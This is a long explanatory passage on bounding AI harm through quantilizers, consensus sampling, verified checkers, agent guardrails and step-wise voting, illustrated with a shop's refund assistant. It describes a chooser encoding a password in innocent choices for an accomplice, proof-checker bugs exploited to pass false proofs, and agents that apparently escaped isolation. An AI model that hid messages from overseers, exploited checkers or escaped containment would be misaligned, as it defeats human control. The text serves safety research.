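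The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the baseline. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the examples of 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. This limit holds even if nobody knows how harmful each action is. Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected usefulness of all strategies that obey the same limit.

Best-of-N selection has the same guarantee as quantilization, with N in place of 1/q, because it makes no action more than N times as likely as it was under the baseline. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* calls it almost as good as quantilization. On average, the best of ten random baseline actions ranks above 91% of the baseline, while a random action from the top tenth ranks above 95%.

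The guarantee holds only if no hidden gains offset the losses. Suppose half of the actions in the baseline secretly gain £1 million and the other half lose £1 million, so the average is zero. A quantilizer may select only from the losing half. Carey proves that if hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only copying the baseline gives any guarantee. If losses are limited and gains are not, either copying the baseline or maximizing gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

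He also ran experiments in three simple simulations with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. An ordinary learning program leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than such programs in all three simulations. They did substantially better than simply copying the human demonstrations only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers had to learn from a limited number of demonstrations, and the theorem does not cover their approximation errors.

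Quantilizers and best-of-N selection both depend on a trusted baseline. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) instead uses k models, of which at least s are safe, without requiring anyone to know which ones. The program draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and calculates the probability that each of the k models gives that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. In each round, the chance of returning a particular answer is therefore the average of its s lowest probabilities. If the program accepts no answer in R rounds, it returns nothing.

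Suppose that one of three models gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.5 and the other two give it one in a million. With s = 2 and R = 10, the program returns that answer with a probability of at most one in 100,000. If two of the models share a flaw, the method no longer helps. Long answers are also a problem, because even safe models may give the same text very different probabilities, and the program will then often return nothing. Models can agree much more easily when they choose from only three labels.

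### When harm lies in the pattern of choices

These bounds apply to single choices. If harms add up, as wrong refunds do, the total expected harm is also at most N times that of the baseline. But some harms arise only from a combination of choices that are harmless on their own. Suppose the chooser has seen a password and selects one of ten innocent drafts for each of twenty letters. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences of selections, enough to encode a random password of ten characters. An accomplice who knows the code and receives the letters could recover the password. The chooser can produce the sequence that encodes it every time, while random selection would produce that sequence with a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

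In general, T separate choices can make a harmful combination up to N^T times as likely, or (1/q)^T times for a quantilizer. Consistent with this, MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One could instead draw N complete sequences from the baseline and select one. The factor would then be N again, but the chooser could no longer pick the best draft for each letter. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to many steps efficiently, but it assumes that the costs of different steps are independent, and a hidden code violates that assumption.

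### When the right action is not on the list

A list also excludes good actions. A customer may want a different size, a partial refund for a scratch, or only an apology. If version B offered only "refund" and "no refund", the model would have to give such a customer one of two wrong answers, even though the limit on losses would still hold. The "person" option works like option E in KnowNo. If E is the right answer, the robot's user has to supply the action.

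If the model sends 5% of the shop's messages to an employee and each takes three minutes, this option takes 2,500 hours of work a year. At 20% it takes 10,000 hours, the work of between five and six full-time employees. The shop can add "exchange" to the list, but then it has to write and check the code that carries out exchanges and retest the model on four labels.

A baseline limits unusually good actions as well as harmful ones. An idea that never occurs in the baseline can never be selected. If a useful idea occurs once in a million drafts, the program needs about 700,000 drafts for an even chance of generating it, and the bound on harm becomes 700,000 × p. To keep that bound below one in a thousand, the baseline's harm rate would have to be below about one in 700 million, which no feasible test could establish. Tasks such as writing software or planning a delivery route have far too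 many good answers for a prepared list, and the best ones may be rare in any baseline.

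## Letting the model propose while a checked program decides

A language model that plans the route of the shop's van doesn't have to choose from a prepared list if a program can check its proposals. The model may propose any route, but the van drives it only if a short program confirms that it includes every address, uses no closed road and ends before the driver's shift does. A program like this is called a checker. It accepts or rejects proposals by a fixed rule, and people can examine whether it applies the rule correctly.

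Let e be the probability that a proposal breaks the rule, and let c be the highest probability with which the checker accepts any rule-breaking proposal. Then

P(a rule-breaking proposal takes effect) ≤ e × c ≤ c

The last expression no longer contains the model's error rate e. An ordinary program always returns the same result for the same proposal in the same situation, so c is either 0 or 1. It is 0 if the checker rejects every proposal that breaks the rule, and 1 if it accepts even one, in which case the bound again depends on how often the model makes that proposal. Testing a checker on a sample of proposals cannot show that c is 0, so this kind of bound needs a proof about the checker's code.

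If c is 0, the total risk stays at zero however many steps a task has. The model can also try again after a rejection without adding risk, whereas the bound for best-of-N selection grows with every draft. The model's error rate still affects how many attempts it needs. If one proposal in fifty is acceptable, it needs fifty attempts on average.

### Checking a mathematical proof

Mathematical proofs suit this approach because a proof that is hard to find can be easy to check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, every step of a proof must follow from axioms or earlier results by a fixed rule, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks the steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this kind of checking in a benchmark of 68 conjectures. A model may submit any proof of a conjecture or its negation, and Epoch accepts it only if it passes Comparator, a proof checker from Lean's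 developers.

An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what the mathematician meant. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a carelessly written statement can be true for a reason unrelated to the original problem. Epoch took the statements of 50 conjectures from a public library and generated the others automatically, and a person then reviewed each generated statement. No checker can do this review, because it requires comparing the formal statement with what a person has in mind.

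The checker may also contain bugs. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) records two in the kernel. On 22 July 2026, the developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The second, fixed on 28 July, let a malicious program inside a proof file make the kernel accept a proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. This bug also affected Comparator. In September, the security company Trail of Bits displayed a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. The "proof" exploited a flaw in a string-handling function outside the kernel, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains.

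A second, independently written checker helps less against deliberate deception than against accidents. An honest mistake will hardly ever trigger a bug in both programs, but someone who knows one bug in each can write a single file that exploits both. In one such case, described in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker. The developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report, but a model trained by rewarding accepted proofs might still find such a bug without anyone intending it.

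### From proofs to actions

In 1997, George Necula proposed that a computer should run an untrusted program only if the program comes with a proof that it is safe. The program's supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, and the computer only has to check it. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) adapts this idea to agents. The language model has to write each intended action in a fixed format. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, then examines the action together with the current state and the safety rules. If the solver finds values that satisfy all three, the action counts as consistent with the rules.

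Checking that an action is consistent with the rules is enough only if the formulas fix every relevant value. If the recorded state doesn't include whether order 17 has already been refunded, the solver can set that value to "not refunded", and a second refund passes. A stricter guardrail would have the solver search for a case that matches the recorded state and the action but breaks a rule, and would allow the action only if the solver proves that no such case exists.

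### Hard-coding the decision

A checker still leaves the choice among acceptable actions to the model. The SatisfIA project, which designs AI agents that do not maximize any objective, would remove that choice too. Its researchers adopt the working hypothesis that the core decision algorithm must be hard-coded rather than learned. They keep this algorithm separate from the world model, whose predictions it uses to choose an action. Their hypothesis rules out a single neural network that turns observations directly into actions.

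Their main reason is that they doubt anyone can write down an objective that would be safe to maximize. People disagree about values, and values are hard to translate into a formula. Even with a good formula, it may be impossible to verify that a trained agent follows it. If people write the decision algorithm themselves, they know its principles in advance and can prove things about it. The researchers ask readers to assume these hypotheses for the sake of argument and describe the project as exploratory.

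In the basic algorithm, the goal is a target for the expected value of some total, such as the number of apples that a household robot brings home:

1. For each situation and action, calculate the lowest and highest expected total that can still follow.
2. Adjust the target for each action, moving it to the nearest value in that action's range if it lies outside.
3. Pick one action whose adjusted target is no higher than the current target and one whose adjusted target is no lower. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the current target.
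4. After the action, rescale the target to the range that is now possible, and repeat.

Suppose that the robot can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which arrives in time with probability 2/3. It can also stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The possible expected totals are 3 to 6 for walking, 2 to 4 for public transport and 0 for staying at home. With a target of 2.5, the robot might take public transport. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the new target on arrival is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. The robot then buys three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4, and the expected total for the whole trip is

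2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5

The researchers prove that the expected total equals the target if the target lies within the possible range at the start and the world model correctly predicts the effects of actions. The proof also assumes a finite number of situations, no loops, and an agent that fully observes its situation. If public transport arrives in time in only half of cases, contrary to the world model's prediction, the robot brings home 1.875 apples on average instead of 2.5.

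A goal of this kind can also be a probability. If acceptable final outcomes count as 1 and all others as 0, the algorithm makes the probability of an acceptable outcome equal to the target. But meeting a target expected value does not by itself ensure safety. The researchers note that an agent could achieve the right expected global temperature by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. They want additional safety criteria to exclude such choices, but their theorem does not provide them.

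The project assumes that the agent already has a good enough world model and leaves learning for later. If a language model provided the predictions, its errors would still affect the result even though it no longer made the decisions. The shop would then have to show that the predictions are accurate, which raises all the difficulties described earlier for bounds that depend on a world model.

### A proof that covers every possible model

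A proof about conventional code needs no such predictions if the safety rule concerns only what the code does. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this to agent frameworks, the software that passes a model's outputs to tools. The framework accepts only typed actions, which are data of a fixed form, such as "refund" followed by an order number. The proof treats the model as a procedure with no body that may return any value of the permitted type at any time. The verifier has to show that the framework obeys the safety policy whichever values are returned.

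For the refund assistant, the policy is that no order is refunded twice, and the proof could use induction. The program keeps a list of the orders it has refunded. When it receives the action "refund order 17", it checks that the order is within the return period and not yet on the list. If so, it pays the recorded price to the original card and adds the order to the list. Otherwise it does nothing. At the start, no order has been refunded. If the policy holds and the list is correct before an action, both are still true afterwards, whatever the action was. The policy therefore holds after any sequence of actions, even one chosen by a highly capable adversary who knows all the code.

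Moon and Varshney first prove that a simple abstract model of the system satisfies the policy for every sequence of actions. They then show that each step of a more detailed model of the framework corresponds to a step of the abstract one, with the same action and a matching effect, so the detailed model also satisfies the policy. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Dafny's compiler then produced the Python program that runs.

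Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. The proof covers three rules: the agent reads files only inside its workspace, it calls only tools on an approved list, and it takes no more than a set number of steps. Dafny verified each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. They also ran the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted effects. They believe nobody had verified an agent framework this way before.

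These rules are modest, and the proof is less informative when the interface permits broader actions. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command on this computer", the model can do anything a command can do while the framework still obeys its policy perfectly. Moon and Varshney therefore want framework designers to offer only a few specific actions. They expect the method to extend to larger frameworks but have not yet shown this for an interface with dozens of actions.

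The theorem does not cover truthfulness because the policy can refer only to actions, their arguments, their recorded effects and the state of the system. If version A can send a reply, the checker can confirm that the reply goes to the customer who wrote and that it is the only one that day. To confirm that the reply is true, a program would have to interpret its meaning, and a classifier that does this has its own error rate. Moon and Varshney suggest using statistical bounds for such properties. The union bound can combine a statistical bound with the theorem's guarantee. If the payment rules can never be broken and at most one reply in 1,000 is false, the probability that a message leads to either harm is at most one in 1,000.

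### When a language model writes the policy

Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal rules. A model with access to the code might write a "safety property" that merely describes what the code already does, so they had the model write the property without seeing the code. They also required that Dafny reject two sabotaged versions of each proof, one with its content removed and one with a plausible mistake.

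These precautions did not catch everything. For comparison, Moon and Varshney also let the model see the code. When the agent was a document-retrieval program that did not fit their template of rules, the model left a field of the template empty, so a rule about every entry in that field was true only because there were no entries. Dafny accepted the proof and all the tests passed. The equivalent in the shop would be proving that every payment in the log is correct when the program never writes to the log. Moon and Varshney propose an extra check that each such field can contain something.

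*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a separate policy for each agent. A user describes a safety requirement in ordinary language. The model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with formal conditions the function must satisfy. It then looks for ambiguities, which the user can resolve. If no user is available, the system chooses the most plausible reading. The function first goes through automatically generated tests. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that it satisfies the conditions, and the model revises the function until the proof succeeds or the attempts run out. When the agent is in use, the system calls this function before each action.

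The proof shows only that the function satisfies the formal conditions. Those conditions may not match what the user meant, and the function may receive the wrong data. In the experiments, a language model extracted the function's arguments from the agent's text. If such a model took an incorrect order date from a customer's letter instead of the correct date from the shop's database, a verified function could approve a refund for a two-year-old order. The shop can avoid this error by having ordinary code read the date from the database.

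Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks on agents, such as instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads. These are the averages over four kinds of attack for two of the four models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: successful attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: completed tasks | Claude Sonnet 4: successful attacks | Claude Sonnet 4: completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 56.7% | 49.9% | 89.0% |
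| A language model judges each case directly | 0.0% | 51.5% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| VeriGuard | 0.0% | 67.3% | 0.0% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard stopped every attack, but so did a language model that received the same information and judged whether the agent was complying with the policy. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that formal verification made the agent safer. Its benefit was that VeriGuard blocked less legitimate work, so the agent completed more tasks. When the researchers added the components one at a time, successful attacks had already fallen to zero before the verification step. Zero successes in 400 attacks, for example, would also only support an upper bound of about 0.75% on the true success rate.

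On a second benchmark, where rules prohibit some users from certain actions on websites, VeriGuard let through 1% of the forbidden actions with two of the three models tested. With GPT-4o, about one refusal in eleven was a mistake. Even if the proofs are correct, such errors can arise in the other two links. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the verification depends on users confirming that the formal conditions express their intent.

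With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the whole task after a violation stopped all attacks but also all useful work. Telling the agent about the violation without blocking anything let 11.9% of attacks succeed. Blocking the tool call and telling the agent about the violation stopped all attacks, and the agent still completed 63.3% of tasks.

### Rules that do not say what the shop meant

Suppose the shop's rule reads "refunds within 30 days", meaning 30 days from the order, but the formal version counts from delivery. If parcels take four days, the program will pay every otherwise valid claim made 31 to 34 days after the order, and each payment will satisfy the verified policy. Language models often make such errors. In the survey by Dantas and colleagues, at most about a third of the translations into a planning language had the correct meaning, and the typical failure was a formula with valid syntax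 but the wrong content. A verifier accepts such a formula, which can give the shop false confidence.

Ordinary testing is fairly good at finding these errors because they tend to be systematic. If a mistranslated rule affects 1% of payments, an employee who checks 299 randomly chosen payments has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong payment. The proof rules out rare departures from the formal rule, which no feasible test would find, while testing can reveal that the rule itself is wrong in common cases. Both may miss a mistake in a clause that applies once in a million orders.

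The shop may also fail to think of a rule. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) look for missing rules with System-Theoretic Process Analysis. This method, which comes from aviation and other high-risk fields, examines interactions between parts instead of the failure of single parts. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change an event and send e-mails. A user books a medical appointment at the time of a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and notifies a colleague in an e-mail whose title reveals what the appointment is for. No attacker is involved, and every tool works as intended.

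The analysis starts by listing the people affected, including those who receive the e-mails, and what each of them values, such as privacy. The developers then ask how the system could cause the loss of any of these things, and write requirements to prevent it. For the calendar, one rule is that an e-mail must not contain data that should be kept private from its recipient, and another is that the agent must notify every participant after changing an event. A program outside the agent is meant to enforce these rules by blocking some calls, requiring others, allowing harmless ones and asking the user about the rest.

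A checker can enforce the first rule by refusing an e-mail, but it cannot make a model send one. To guarantee the notifications, ordinary code has to send them. The two rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues describe a cautious policy that forbids e-mails once the agent has listed the calendar events, because anything the agent has read may influence what it writes later. An agent that had to look at the calendar could not then notify anyone. They suggest approved templates as one solution, similar to the standard letters in version B.

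Doshi and colleagues tested their rules with Alloy, a program that searches all sequences of events up to a set length. It quickly found a leak without the rules and none with them, and useful sequences remained possible under the rules. The test covers only an abstract model in which every piece of data already has a correct label, such as "private", and the search could miss a leak that needs a longer sequence. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. They also limit their proposal to agents with a specific task, because they consider it too difficult to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent.

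### Permitted actions that are harmful together

Checking each action separately is not enough. Doshi and colleagues cite a case in which an agent with access to GitHub, a site for sharing code, read private files and then published their contents. In the shop, version A could change the card on a customer's record and later refund an order to that card.

A checker can prevent known harmful combinations of actions if it remembers earlier ones. Moon and Varshney's policies may refer to the state of the system, so a rule could refuse refunds for 30 days after a change of card. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a program that applies each tool call to a copy of its world model, checks the result against the rules, undoes the change, and carries out the call only if the rules permit it. This works well for a database,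 which can be copied exactly, but the program can only predict effects on people.

It is hard to think of all the combinations of tool calls. With 20 tools there are 400 ordered pairs of calls and 8,000 ordered triples, before counting their different arguments. An agent that finds one route blocked may also take another, as in the study of transactions that Dantas and colleagues discuss.

A rule about the final effect is often better than rules about the routes to it. If version A had version B's rule that money returns only to the card used for the order, changing the card on record would not redirect a refund. The rule also covers routes that nobody has thought of, as long as they end at the payment program. This approach is harder to apply to secrets, because the harmful effect is a text that reveals something, and a checker that cannot interpret text has to block either the reading of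 secrets or the writing of text.

### Effects that do not pass through the checker

Moon and Varshney's theorem does not cover effects that bypass the verified interface. It requires an assumption they call effect exclusivity, meaning that every effect the agent can have on the outside world goes through a typed action and appears in the formal model. Direct access to files or the network violates this assumption, as do bugs in the Python software, the operating system or the hardware.

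The assumption can fail even in a system designed around a checker. In one experiment in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification*, three tools produced an effect that a spatial rule was supposed to restrict, because their calls never reached that rule. The assumption can also fail on a large scale. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents reached another company's systems, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

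Defenders of the approach reply that such a theorem at least identifies the boundary that engineers have to secure. Moon and Varshney list everything their guarantee relies on: the policy, the correspondence between the formal model and the program, the absence of other routes, the small piece of code that turns the model's output into typed actions, and Dafny with its compiler. The list does not include the model or its training. If harm occurs anyway, engineers can look for the cause in the listed places and repair it. Other recent designs state their boundaries similarly. *CONTINUITY* (2026) treats an action proposed by a model as data until a deterministic verifier admits it, and does not cover attackers who control every route to an effect. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects an agent's long-term memory, proves its theorems for an arbitrary model but states that they do not establish the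 accuracy of a language model used as a verifier.

Experience with verified software supports this reply. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports two bugs in a verified program, and a commenter points out that both lay outside what the proofs covered. One came from a missing specification, and the other was in the software that runs Lean programs. Nobody has a comparable list of places to look when a neural network misbehaves.

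But identifying a boundary does not secure it. Moon and Varshney argue that their remaining assumption, that the formal description matches the running system, does not weaken as models become more capable. The code does stay the same, but a more capable model is more likely to find and use a mismatch. A gap that no customer or older model would have found can be harmless for years and then become dangerous when the shop installs a better model. GPT-5.6 Sol helped find a bug in Lean's kernel, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

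In the earlier accounting rule, P(harm) ≤ ε + P(not A), the proof reduces ε to zero for the harms that the policy covers, leaving only doubt about the assumptions. Suppose the shop's owner is 99% sure that version A has no other way to make payments, 99% sure that the formal rules mean what she intended, and 99.9% sure of the code and the tools used to verify it. Her bound on the probability of any wrongful payment in a year is then 1% + 1% + 0.1% = 2.1%. She could not have come near this figure by testing the free agent. However, the figure is her degree of belief, and a longer proof would not reduce it.

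The owner can reduce how much money she loses if she is wrong by setting a second limit outside the payment program. A daily maximum in that program is useless if version A finds a way around the program. If the bank enforces the maximum on an account that the shop uses only for refunds, the limit still holds when the payment program fails. Version A must not be able to change the bank's limit, so the owner should keep the account's password off any computer the agent can reach.

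## Splitting a long task into small steps and voting on each

A checker needs a rule that a program can apply, and many decisions have no such rule. A developer can still put the same question to a language model several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this at every step of a very long task. Their system, MAKER, works as follows:

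1. Divide the task into the smallest possible steps, each with a single decision.
2. For each step, call a language model with only the information that the step requires.
3. Discard any answer that is too long or has the wrong format, and call the model again. Every other answer counts as one vote.
4. Repeat until one answer has k more votes than any other, accept it and go on to the next step.

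### A million moves without an error

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution in one answer became unreliable beyond five or six disks.

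Each call in MAKER received the previous move, the current position of the disks and a known strategy for the puzzle. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next call. After estimating the error rates of several models on a sample of steps, Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. It made a mistake in roughly one call in 1,000. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, so the program discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens. With k = 3, MAKER solved the puzzle without error.

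The run took at least three calls per step, or more than three million in total. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that their choice of model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been even cheaper, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

One successful run shows, with 95% confidence, only that the system succeeds at least 5% of the time. The argument for a higher success rate relies on a formula.

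### Why a lead of a few votes is enough

Suppose that each step has two possible answers and that each vote is independently right with probability r > 1/2. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If it contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k right ones, and its probability is r^(j+k) × (1 − r)^j. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability r^j × (1 − r)^(j+k). The first sequence is (r/(1 − r))^k times as probable as the second, whatever j is. Since the ratio is the same for every such pair, it also holds for the totals:

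P(right answer wins) / P(wrong answer wins) = (r/(1 − r))^k

One of the answers eventually wins with probability 1, so

P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − r)/r)^k)

and the probability that all s steps are correct is this value to the power s. For r = 0.99 and s = 1,000,000:

| Required lead k | Error per step | All steps correct | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ | 1.0 |
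| 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 99% | 4.1 |

Each additional vote of lead divides the error per step by r/(1 − r), which is 99 here, so the same reliability is possible over 99 times as many steps. By the union bound, the whole task fails with probability at most η if

k ≥ ln(s/η) / ln(r/(1 − r))

The required lead k therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s. For η = 5%, a million steps need k = 4 and a billion steps need k = 6. The accuracy of a single call, r, matters more. At r = 0.6, a million steps need a lead of 42 votes, which takes about 210 calls per step.

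The method also depends on keeping the steps small. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves at r = 0.99 per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would get every move right, and voting would require enough samples for that answer to appear repeatedly.

If the formula held for version B of the refund assistant, it would bound error rates too low to establish by testing alone. A test on 3,000 messages with no errors shows that the model mislabels at most one message in 1,000. With a lead of three votes, the formula would then give an error rate of at most one in a billion, which would take three billion error-free trials to establish directly.

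### Steps on which every call is wrong

The formula assumes that r is the same for every step. Suppose the model always labels 999 messages out of 1,000 correctly and always mislabels the remaining one. The error rate of a single call is still 1 in 1,000, but voting doesn't reduce it, because every call on the difficult message returns the same wrong label. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such mistakes self-consistent errors, and classifies an error as self-consistent if 15 further random samples all have the same meaning as the wrong answer.

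If the wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting lowers the chance of success. A step with r = 0.4 succeeds 40% of the time with a single call, 23% with k = 3 and 1.7% with k = 10. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one must be more common than any other single answer for voting to help, but it doesn't need a majority.

As the number of votes per step grows, the error rate approaches the share of steps on which a single vote is right less than half the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this for majority voting. To claim an error rate of 10⁻⁷, the shop would therefore have to show that at most one message in ten million is such a step, which again takes about 30 million test messages. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to redundant aircraft software.

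Version B gains little from voting. A vote over unlimited samples would return the model's most likely label, but the shop's program can find that label with one call if it has access to the label probabilities. Voting is more useful when the model reasons before it answers, or when the supplier hides the probabilities.

Before their main run, Meyerson and colleagues looked for shared errors by testing GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps. They found no step that it got wrong both times. This was a weak test because, at an error rate of one in 1,000, the first run would contain about ten errors, and seeing none of them repeated is compatible with a quarter of all errors recurring.

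The main run had shared errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. Meyerson and colleagues counted many more such steps when they accepted long answers and repaired faulty formatting. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed some of these shared errors, which they consider the main benefit of the third rule.

One step needed 18 votes. The winner finished three votes ahead, so at least eight of the 18 were wrong. In the wrong answers that the paper prints, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. These answers gave the same move but different resulting positions, and MAKER counts two answers as the same only if both the move and the position match. This split the wrong votes between two candidates and made it easier for the right answer to win.

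*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) notes that, for a known and fixed r, only the size of the lead matters, so a result of 10 to 7 would be as convincing as 3 to 0. But when r varies between steps, a long vote suggests that the step is difficult. The shop could send such cases to an employee, though this would not catch a mistake that all the calls agree on.

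### A puzzle on which voting fails

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested a close relative of MAKER on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. Two blocks of n pieces, one red and one blue, have to change places along a single row, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contained a winning strategy and each call made one move. The table gives the share of puzzles that OpenAI's o4-mini solved:

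| Method | n = 11 (143 moves) | n = 12 (168 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% |
| Voting with a lead of three | 76% | 16% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% |

Voting helped a lot but still failed on most puzzles of only 168 moves. The model's error rate was close to zero on nearly all moves but more than half on a few. Its typical mistake was to drop one piece when copying a long row of identical pieces. Voting works on the Towers of Hanoi because the same model's error rate was at most 8% on every step with up to 12 disks.

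LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's method, first samples several independent answers from the model and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they differ, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the program takes a vote on what these predictions imply for the next move. The model may get a step right as part of a longer sequence even if it gets that step wrong in isolation. At n = 12, LEAD used about 5.6 million tokens per puzzle, compared with 1.3 million for plain voting. The longer predictions are made only when the first answers differ. On the largest puzzles for two other models, those answers often agreed on a mistake, and the researchers had to raise the number of first votes to 70.

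Making more calls has also failed to help on tasks other than puzzles. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models voted on behalf of people. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the people, and Llama did so for 84–90%. For the worst-represented group, the error rate after five runs was not statistically distinguishable from the rate after one run.

### Voters from different companies

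An obvious remedy is to let different models vote. Pushkin and Abbé found that models from different developers mostly failed on different moves in their puzzle, so a mixed vote might help there. Evidence from questions of knowledge and judgment is much less encouraging.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. More accurate models would therefore raise r in the formula but make its independence assumption less accurate.

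*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting does not identify which one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for models that grade other models' answers. The best single judge did better than the full panel of nine, whose votes were equivalent to about two independent votes.

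If each pair of n voters has correlation γ, their average varies as much as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. This is the number of effective votes. As n grows, it approaches 1/γ, so at γ = 0.1 even a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of this correlation may reflect the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

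To see the effect on the million-step calculation, one needs a model of how difficulty varies between steps. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) assumes that each voter's result depends on a factor common to all voters and a private one, both following a bell curve. If ρ is the correlation that the common factor creates, an unlimited majority vote is still wrong with probability

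Φ(−Φ⁻¹(r)/√ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. For r = 0.99, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Lowest possible error per step | Expected errors in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 500 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 × 10⁻³ | 4,600 |

With independent votes, k = 4 was enough for an error of 10⁻⁸ per step. Here, no number of votes achieves this unless ρ is below about 0.17. The measured correlations above are not values of ρ, so they can't be used directly in the table. No one knows whether the bell curve describes the rare, very difficult steps that decide the result.

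### Tasks that do not divide into votes

The Towers of Hanoi suits MAKER unusually well because the strategy is known in advance, the position of the disks contains everything the next call needs, and each step has exactly one right answer. A short program could also solve the puzzle or check every move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the puzzle to study how reliably language models carry out instructions. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from Cognizant, where most of them work, lists applying the method to creative reasoning and planning as the next goal.

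Open-ended work lacks these features. If version A drafts a reply to a customer five times, it may produce five good replies with no two alike, and none will ever lead by three votes. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another language model could decide which answers are equivalent, but that model would also make errors. They also assume that someone has already defined the steps, and leave open whether some important problems have no usable division into steps, or have one that takes too much work to find.

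In a first attempt to automate the splitting, they had GPT-4.1 mini break multiplication problems into simpler parts, with a vote on each split and each result. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, though these problems, too, have only one right answer each.

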